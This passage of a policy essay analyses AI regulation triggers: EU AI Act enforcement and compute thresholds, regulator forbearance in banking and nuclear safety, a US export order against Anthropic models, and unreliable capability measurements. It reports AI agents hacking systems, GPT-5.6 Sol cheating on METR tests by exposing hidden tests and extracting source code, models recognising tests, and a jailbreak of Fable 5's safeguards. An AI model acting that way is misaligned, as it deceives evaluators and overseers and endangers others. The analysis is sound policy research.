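Providers of new models have owed these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission appointed the panel on June 1, 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so no one could issue a qualified alert during the first ten months that the duties applied.

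Before August 2026, the Commission also relied heavily on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model in May 2026, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly.

That summer's hacking incidents happened just as the enforcement powers took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about them before they became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). On July 31 an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

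In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq. It asked leading developers about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already in use. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A provider that ignores such a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

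The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control, the monitoring of models and recursive self-improvement. On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including some from the panel. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the office asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

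Fourteen weeks passed between the official's remark in July and the detailed questions about the incidents. The Commission had sent requests on related matters in August, but it was still gathering basic facts in November. Virkkunen said a formal investigation could follow.

In these steps, the AI Office was checking whether companies had met their existing duties, not moving any model into a class with heavier obligations, so none was an escalation in the sense used here. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, describes a panel still working out the scope of its first projects and mentions no qualified alert or designation. The Commission does not appear to have announced a qualified alert, a designation or a successful rebuttal by then.

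The Commission also has to publish a list of models with systemic risk under Article 52, but no such list appears to be public. This makes the lack of known rebuttals hard to interpret. The Commission doesn't have to publish a decision that accepts a provider's arguments, so it could have granted an exemption without outsiders knowing.

The lack of designations is weak evidence about whether the Commission is choosing not to use this power. The incidents that worried it most came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose largest models very probably exceed 10²⁵ operations by a wide margin. The presumption would already cover those models, so designating them would have added nothing. A better test would be a small model that turned out to be good at hacking, but no such case has become public.

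There is slightly more evidence about the presumption. The two companies reported incidents to the Commission, which did not first have to decide that their models were dangerous. But both had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, so they might have cooperated anyway. A harder test would be a company that had trained a fairly ordinary model just above the threshold and wanted to avoid the cost of complying.

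The Digital Markets Act, an older EU law, gives some idea of how the Commission might treat such a company. It presumes that the largest online platforms are "gatekeepers" but lets them rebut this presumption, under a provision worded almost the same as Article 52. In September 2023 the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. It rejected those of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which challenged the decision in court and lost. So the Commission can apply this kind of standard without rejecting everyone. But it had good data on how many people used those services, whereas evidence about what a model can do is much less settled.

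A separate dispute concerns models that are still being tested, as OpenAI's were when they attacked Hugging Face. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. The dispute could well end up in court. The official's position also fits awkwardly with the guidelines, which require a provider to assess risks from the start of the main training run. The two are compatible if that requirement takes effect, retroactively, only when the provider markets the model. In that case, a company that kept its most capable model for internal research might have no duties under the Act until such an incident occurred.

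### Whether 10²⁵ is out of date

The threshold dates from 2023, when very few models came near it. Luca Bertuzzi (2025), who covers EU technology policy for the news service MLex, reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who now sits on the scientific panel, also supported a revision.

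Estimates of how many models exceed the threshold vary. Tech Jack Solutions attributes a count of 12 "notable" models in April 2026 to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* relays a figure of more than 30 a month later. Both figures are second-hand, and they probably use different definitions, because the gap is too large to be one month's growth. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months.

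Whether the threshold is out of date depends on its purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations falls further behind them, and the presumption becomes wrong for more of the models it covers. If the threshold is meant to identify models with high-impact capabilities, the Commission should raise it.

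But a model doesn't become harmless because a better one exists. Training methods also improve, so the same compute produces a more capable model each year. If they became twice as efficient every year, 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would achieve what took 8 × 10²⁵ in 2023. Someone worried about whether a model can help build a weapon could use this as a reason to keep the threshold where it is or lower it. Article 51 lists "algorithmic improvements" among the reasons to update the threshold but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it, so the Act is compatible with both views.

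The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Under Article 51, it "shall" do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission judges when that is. In July 2025 it planned to brief governments that September, and it preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. By February 2026 an internal document listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. The amendments that took effect in July didn't change the threshold. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, they also didn't suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

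The Commission's reasons can only be inferred. It had expert advice available, since its own research service, the JRC (2025), had published a report on compute thresholds for the Act. It may have wanted to avoid changing the threshold just as enforcement began, and Bertuzzi presents the issue as a conflict between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules. It may also have wanted to avoid appearing to exempt French and German companies.

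If the threshold stays at 10²⁵ operations when most models above it are no longer among the most advanced, many providers will have a good argument for an exemption that was meant to be exceptional. The AI Office would then have to spend its time on rebuttals from providers of ordinary models, and exemptions could become routine.

Raising the threshold to 10²⁶, the figure in the American laws, would remove that burden at once. It would also release every model between the two figures without individual review, and the heavier duties would not apply to any dangerous model among them unless the Commission designated it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the same internal document put the criteria for designation among the tasks to postpone. The Commission can still use the criteria already in the annex, but a higher threshold would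 make the EU depend much more on a power that the Commission has apparently never used.

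## Do officials with discretion escalate in time?

The regulator in the earlier game lost more by escalating than it gained, so it did nothing. Real officials hold back for several reasons, and a remedy for one may be useless against another. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022), who study bank supervisors, mention the wish to hide weak skills or past mistakes, the fear of starting a panic, the fear of losing an election, and a shortage of staff. For AI, it helps to separate four causes:

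| Cause | Why the official holds back | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The official serves the firms it regulates | Auditors whom the firms don't choose |
| Political pressure | Politicians want no bad news yet | Decision-makers whom politicians can't dismiss |
| Fear of being wrong | A mistaken order brings blame, while a delay may go unnoticed | A standard of proof fixed in advance |
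| Fear of harming a weak or vital industry | The order would do real damage | Milder measures and prepared substitutes |

The best measurements come from banking, where governments have intervened hundreds of times and researchers can look up the dates.

### Before and after elections

Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, followed large private banks in 21 emerging economies through the 1990s. About a quarter of them failed within seven years, meaning the government took them over or revoked their licences. Governments were much less likely to do this before an election than after one, even after Brown and Dinç allowed for the state of the economy and of each bank.

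Liu and Ngo (2014) found that a US bank was about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election for governor. The law sets these election dates years ahead, so governors can't pick a time when the banks look healthy, as governments that choose their election dates might. The drop in failures was twice as large where the governor also controlled both houses of the state legislature. That difference is hard to explain economically, so political pressure is the likelier cause.

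None of the American proposals described earlier fully removes this pressure. Under Lieu's bill, the president could dismiss the secretary who decides, and under Anthropic's draft, a political appointee would still choose whether to go to the judge.

### When the whole industry is in trouble

In 2011 the same economists returned to these banks with a different question. In Brown and Dinç's *Too Many to Fail?*, governments took over or closed 40 of 164 private banks between 1994 and 2000, while other firms bought another 32. The purchases complicate the analysis, because once a rival has bought a weak bank, nobody can tell whether the government would have stepped in. Brown and Dinç therefore estimated the two outcomes together. In simplified form, the rate at which governments intervene in banks that have survived until time t is

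λ(t) = b(t) · exp(βX + μ)

Here b(t) is a baseline rate that changes over time, X is a set of measured circumstances, β is how much each one matters, and μ stands for the bank's unmeasured features. When the health of the country's other banks, one of the circumstances in X, rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the rate of intervention rises by about 15 to 40%. Governments were therefore slower to act against a failing bank when the country's other banks were weak too. The effect was stronger for larger banks and for governments with large budget deficits, which suggests that some governments couldn't afford to act.

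A Bank of England working paper, *Too many to fail*, explains why a regulator might do this even with good intentions. Healthy banks can buy a few failed ones, but if many fail at once, too few buyers remain, and rescuing some of the banks does less damage than liquidating them. This is another case of time inconsistency, because banks that expect a joint rescue have a reason to take the same risks as each other.

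AI developers could end up in a similar position. When an official suspends one company's model, its customers can move to a rival. But if every leading model crosses the same threshold within a few months, suspending them all would leave customers without an alternative, so the official has the strongest reason to wait when the danger is most widespread.

Waiting may be right for a while, but evidence from banking suggests that it can do more damage later. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares US states during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many mortgage lenders became insolvent. States with more forbearance, or leniency toward distressed lenders, initially had more lending and real estate activity, but they had larger declines in credit, real estate and output after forbearance ended in 1989. The study's estimates imply that stricter policy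 could have avoided the recession of 1990–1991, though a comparison between states is limited evidence for such a large claim.

Officials may find it easier to act if the service can continue. In 34 of the 40 interventions that Brown and Dinç recorded, the government kept the bank running. The nearest equivalent for AI is the measure in Lieu's bill that moves customers to an earlier version of a model. This measure works only if the developer has kept that version ready.

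### Two supervisors for the same bank

To test whether an official is lenient, a researcher would ideally have two officials judge the same firm. US law comes close to this by having state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, an arrangement that dates from the 1990s and follows a fixed cycle of 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends in a rating that covers the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market risk. Because the turns follow a fixed schedule, federal examiners are no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank is in worse shape.

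Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal supervisors nevertheless lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then raised some of them again. The gap was widest for the rating of management, where examiners have the most room for judgment. These ratings are findings in the terms used here, so state supervisors were lenient before anyone had to decide on a penalty.

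States whose supervisors were more lenient than federal ones had more bank failures, and those failures cost more to clean up. A wider gap between a bank's state and federal ratings also predicted severe trouble later. Both findings suggest that federal examiners were not simply too harsh.

Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment explained more of the leniency than anything else they tested, and that shortages of money and skilled staff also played a part. They found no support for corruption as a cause, including the "revolving door", in which officials go easy on firms that might later hire them. Their 2012 draft had named capture by the industry as a partial explanation. The later result doesn't rule out capture elsewhere, but it suggests that rules about officials' future jobs would have done little to reduce leniency toward these banks. More examiners, or examiners who answered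 to someone outside the state, would probably have done more.

### Auditors who need to be invited back

AI has few regulators so far, but outside auditors already face a version of regulatory capture. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, depends on developers for access. According to Jefferson Public Radio, METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them.

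METR's admission is believable because METR gains nothing by making it. It is evidence that auditors face pressure, but not that any of them softened a report. Banning fees that depend on the result, as Anthropic's draft does, wouldn't remove the pressure, because an auditor with a fixed fee still wants the next contract. California's panel went further and suggested that the state assign the auditors. It also wants the state to revoke the licences of auditors that lose their independence or lack technical skill.

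A state that assigned auditors could rotate them on a fixed schedule, as bank examiners are rotated, and then check whether some were consistently easier on the same developer. With five developers each audited twice a year, the state would have only ten results a year to compare, so it would take many years to learn much. By comparison, American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* counts about 5,000 state-chartered banks under the two federal agencies in the rotation.

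### What late closure costs

Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated what the US government lost by closing 433 banks too late between 2007 and 2014. The closures cost an estimated $49.8 billion. Regulators could have saved up to $18.5 billion of that, or 37%, by closing each bank as soon as it failed a stricter test of its health. The banks typically failed that test 12 to 18 months before regulators closed them.

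The $18.5 billion is an upper estimate, and it comes only from banks that failed. Other banks may have crossed the same threshold and recovered. Closing them would have been unnecessary, and the cost of doing so would reduce the saving.

All 433 closures came after Congress had tried to stop regulators from waiting. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how regulators had dealt with troubled banks. GAO's *Bank Supervision* concluded that regulators could and should have acted more forcefully in 37 of 72 cases, and it called for a "tripwire" system. That year Congress passed a law requiring regulators to take stronger measures as a bank's capital falls below set levels. At the lowest level, they normally have 90 days to close the bank or take control of it.

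In the earlier game, a developer bought safeguards if it put the chance of escalation above 30%. Regulators acted forcefully enough in at most 35 of those 72 cases, or 49%, which would be a high enough chance for the developer to buy safeguards. But if the chance fell by 45% before an election, as in Liu and Ngo's study, it would be only 27%, and a developer that could choose its timing would skip the safeguards. This rough calculation combines two different kinds of government action, so it only illustrates how a regulator can be tough enough on average and still fail to deter developers at a predictable time, such as before an election.

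The 1991 law did not prevent the next wave of bank failures. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 since 2007, which cost the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. According to American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*, the mandatory measures had done little to save troubled banks or limit the cost because capital levels lag behind other signs of a bank's health. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) judged that regulators had applied the law appropriately but that a capital-based framework had inherent limits.

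So the law seems to have made officials act once a bank crossed the threshold, but banks could still delay crossing it by being slow to admit losses on bad loans. Cole and White therefore recommend that regulators make banks recognise such losses sooner. The equivalent for AI would be a rule about when developers must test.

### The reactor at Davis-Besse

Fear of being wrong is harder to find in statistics, but one case from nuclear power shows it. In early 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. If such a crack went all the way around, pressure inside the vessel could eject the nozzle and let cooling water escape. The NRC, whose Action Matrix appeared earlier, wanted the most vulnerable plants to check their nozzles by the end of the year.

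FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to keep the reactor running until it stopped for refuelling at the end of March 2002. In November 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by December 31. The NRC never issued the order and instead agreed with the company on a shutdown date of February 16, 2002.

When workers finally inspected the lid, they found a hole, which was worse than cracks. Acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only the stainless steel lining still held in the reactor's high-pressure water, and it was less than half an inch thick and hadn't been designed for that purpose.

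The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown. He also found that the agency had informally required near-absolute proof of danger before acting. The NRC's chairman disputed the criticism. The staff had also worked from bad information. FirstEnergy admitted in 2006 that employees had misled the agency about the lid's condition, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

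Protecting the official from blame would therefore have addressed only one of the two causes. A written standard would have helped more, for instance one requiring a plant with known warning signs to shut down unless its operator could show that the nozzles were sound. Such a rule would have closed Davis-Besse before anyone knew about the hole, which was not the danger the staff had in mind.

The delay lasted 47 days, and the lining held. Had the hole gone undiscovered, the NRC's decision would have looked like a sensible compromise.

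### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

American officials moved much faster in June 2026, when they used export controls against Anthropic. The company released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that led the company to withdraw both. The letter covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

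According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two legal grounds. One was a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had long held that using software over the internet doesn't count as exporting it, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

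The government based the directive on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days in all.

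By then Anthropic had tested the claim. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same code. If that is right, the order was a false alarm, at least as a response to this report. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The department has not published its own technical case. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

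Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic with Commerce's directive, because the Pentagon had already acted against the company in February (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). OpenAI got gentler treatment. The White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, and it agreed (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). The difference doesn't prove favouritism, because OpenAI had shown its model to the government before launch and Commerce had a specific report about Fable 5. But Commerce had no published standard for comparing the two cases.

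The terms of release add to the worry. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models as well, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). An official who can switch off a company's best product is in a strong position to ask for other things. Mehta calls this the inverse of capture, in which the regulator becomes the threat. His safeguards include judicial review, limits on how the government may use what companies report, and powers that expire unless legislators renew them.

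Anthropic wants a common scale for judging methods of getting around safeguards. It would rate how much ability a method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon method would score low on added ability. Officials could use such a scale much as bank regulators use the credit-to-GDP gap, explaining any departures from it. But the scale would apply to the companies drafting it, so someone else would have to set the scores that trigger action.

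### When speed is the mistake

Acting too quickly can also do harm in banking. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* warns that a "triggerhappy" supervisor could cause a collapse that waiting would have avoided. *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution* uses a mathematical model of a regulator watching depositors withdraw their money, and finds that the best policy can involve deliberate delay.

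The study of developing countries still concludes that supervisors there should have less discretion to wait, partly because they have worse information and their interests diverge further from the public's. AI regulators also have poor information, but that makes a fixed trigger less accurate too. The argument for less discretion therefore works only if the trigger measures the danger better than the regulators can judge it.

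### Four designations that ended

US financial law shows what can happen to a discretionary power over several administrations. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators under the Treasury Secretary. The council can vote by a two-thirds majority to place a large nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten the whole financial system. This power resembles the European Commission's power to designate an AI model that falls below the compute threshold.

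The council designated the insurers AIG and Prudential and the lender GE Capital in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued and won in 2016, partly because the council had not considered what designation would cost the company. The council released GE Capital that year, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no company designated.

The council then changed its own rules. In 2019 it decided to try other remedies first, and to weigh costs, benefits and the likelihood of distress before designating anyone. It dropped those requirements in 2023, and a 2026 proposal would partly reverse that change, as Mehta notes. None of this required Congress to amend the council's basic power. A developer facing a similar body would have to guess who would be in office when its model was ready.

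The power did have some effect while the council was using it. GE Capital sold most of its business, partly to escape the designation, and became much less of a danger to the financial system. Similarly, the developer in the game buys safeguards when it expects escalation.

### From thousands of banks to a few developers

The effect sizes in the banking studies probably don't carry over to AI. A figure like 45% is an average over many banks and officials. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and, in the United States, perhaps one or two officials who could stop them, so one secretary's temperament could matter more than any of the causes in the table.

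Officials may well be more afraid of harming a vital industry in AI than in banking. A bank that regulators close is usually already insolvent, while a developer that crosses a warning threshold may be growing fast and supplying much of the economy. Each leading developer also makes up a large part of its industry, and Brown and Dinç found more forbearance towards large banks in a weak system. Governments that see AI as a contest with a foreign rival have another reason to wait. An international body could be even slower if its members must agree before it acts.

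When regulators close a bank late, the insurance fund pays depositors, auditors add up the losses, and Congress can ask who waited too long. But if an official fails to act against a dangerous AI model and no harm follows, nobody learns that it was a mistake. Officials will then get less practice at judging when to act, and legislators will find it harder to tell forbearance from good judgment.

With AI, elections could even hasten escalation. Closing a local bank upsets its borrowers and employees, so a governor prefers to wait until after the vote. But a president whose voters feared AI might gain more by ordering a dramatic shutdown just before an election than by waiting.

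## Are AI measurements reliable enough to trigger duties without review?

In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and got three incompatible results from one set of runs. METR's best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which for METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's interim submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended on how it scored those attempts:

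| Cheating counts as | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards the attempt) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a law required an outside evaluation of any model with a horizon of 40 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol would need an evaluation under the other two methods but not under the first, even though the model had done exactly the same things.

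Lawmakers could choose the scoring method in advance, which would make the trigger predictable but not necessarily accurate. A model that cheats on a task may also be able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its skill. Counting it as a success treats cheating as skill at writing software. The standard method gives lower scores to models that cheat more, even though cheating is part of the danger if the law is meant to catch models that escape their developers' control.

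The rule would also have to account for the width of the intervals. If it required strong evidence that the horizon exceeded 40 hours, it would not apply under either of the first two methods. If it applied unless the testers could rule out a horizon of 40 hours, it would apply under both, though only just under the first.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI progress. From these it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond existing models and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. This judgment was probably more reliable than any of the three figures, but an automatic trigger could not take it into account.

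### The software around the model

Testing a model requires a *harness*, the software that shows the model its task, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can matter. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and tested GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. Its Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations.

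The headline scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, but they came from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A trigger set at 80% would apply in every row with the Provider Adapter and in none with the Standard harness.

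ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as a way to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter as a measure of what a model can do with its developer's tools. The second measure should usually matter more for a safety law, because customers and attackers may have those tools too. But a common harness treats rivals alike, which is one of the attractions of an automatic trigger. ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test for anything dangerous, and a test of weapons knowledge might depend much less on what the model remembers between steps.

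OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and summarising old messages raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI had a reason to look for this error because it wanted a higher score, but it would have had a reason not to look if a high score had meant heavier duties.

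Comparisons over time can go wrong in the same way. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news outlets, including TNW itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness (Standard). That looks like a thirteenfold gain between models. With the same harness, the gain was eightfold, which is still very large, but a rule triggered by sudden jumps should use the eightfold figure.

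### Tests that show only a minimum

*Weak elicitation* means that a test fails to bring out what a model can do, perhaps because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little computing time or the wrong tools. It tends to produce misses rather than false alarms, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better help, whereas a model that completes the task can clearly do it.

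Britain's AI Security Institute treats its own results as minimums. It spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. Results this consistent are unlikely to be luck. But now that a model succeeds every time, the success rate can't distinguish it from a much more capable successor. If a law set a second, higher threshold for hacking, this test couldn't show when a model had reached it.

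Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

### Too few long tasks

METR's estimates become unstable for capable models because of how it calculates them. It fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. In simplified form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

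P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Suppose a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks and the test contains nothing longer. Its horizon is 32 hours if the slope β is 1 and 128 hours if β is 0.5, so the slope determines whether the model reaches the 40-hour trigger. Shorter tasks give some idea of the slope, but only longer ones can show whether it stays the same beyond eight hours.

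Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used for GPT-5.6 Sol would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had the same problem earlier with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, where cheating was hardly an issue. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for that model, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, which METR's David Rein called "extremely noisy".

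METR has since added much longer tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks are open-ended. In one, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks resemble real research more closely, but a person has to score them. A duty triggered by those scores would depend on someone's judgment even if the law called the trigger automatic.

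The human times are also uncertain. METR normally takes the average time of the people who completed a task and treats it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical by about as much as individual testers differ from one another. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then mean anything from 17 to 92 hours. Including people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

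METR's horizons have doubled about every four months, so if the human times were off by a factor of 2.3, a duty would begin roughly five months too early or too late. The doubling time was far more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

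More fundamentally, even an exact time horizon may be a weak indicator of danger. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR measures performance on contrived tasks against a small and unrepresentative group of people. Most tasks in the original suite involve no other agents, carry few penalties for mistakes and have answers that a computer can check. METR acknowledges these differences from real work. They matter less when a trigger leads to a closer look than when it halts a model.

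### What training compute leaves out

Training compute avoids most of these difficulties because a developer can calculate it from its own records. Its main weakness is that it doesn't capture ability a model gains after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews three ways this can happen. Users can give the model more computing time for each problem, developers can connect it to tools and a lasting memory, and engineers can compress it to run on ordinary computers.

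A simple example illustrates the effect of extra computing time. Suppose a model finds a working attack on 5% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and the user can tell when one has worked. The chance of at least one success rises from 5% with one attempt to 99.4% with 100 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), although the model's training compute is unchanged.

Ansari suggests that such methods might let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations match one that would otherwise need 10²⁶. These figures are illustrative, not measured. If they were right, the smaller model would use a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations (which the Commission may revise) but perform like a model trained with ten times the threshold. Ansari also draws on research by Pistillo and Villalobos to list ways to keep training compute low, such as starting from a smaller existing model or reusing parts of other models.

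Ansari would still keep compute thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve attention. They suit this purpose because they can apply before there is a model to test, but compute is a much weaker basis for a halt.

### A threshold inside the margin of error

*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) explains that Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time its AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one year. Someone may already have measured the company crossing that threshold. However, in September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" and that external testing was consistent with this.

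METR did some external testing of Claude Opus 5.5, using five tasks over ten business days. But in its published summary, METR (2026) says the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Separately, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its report in November. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the report estimated that Anthropic's test scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment was about twice the earlier pace, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

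Whether that crosses the threshold depends on how much of the speed-up is "AI-attributable". According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is about 80%. AI would then account for about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase from 1 to 1.9, so the AI-attributable figure would be about 1.72, below the threshold. The same calculation at the top of the interval gives 2.44, well above it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

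An automatic trigger at exactly 2 could not have settled this, because the data are compatible with figures on both sides. A presumption could have settled what to do by assigning the burden of proof. The duty would probably apply if Anthropic had to show that it was below 2 to avoid it, but probably not if METR had to show that Anthropic was above 2. Outsiders can't easily check either conclusion, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

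### Ten incidents

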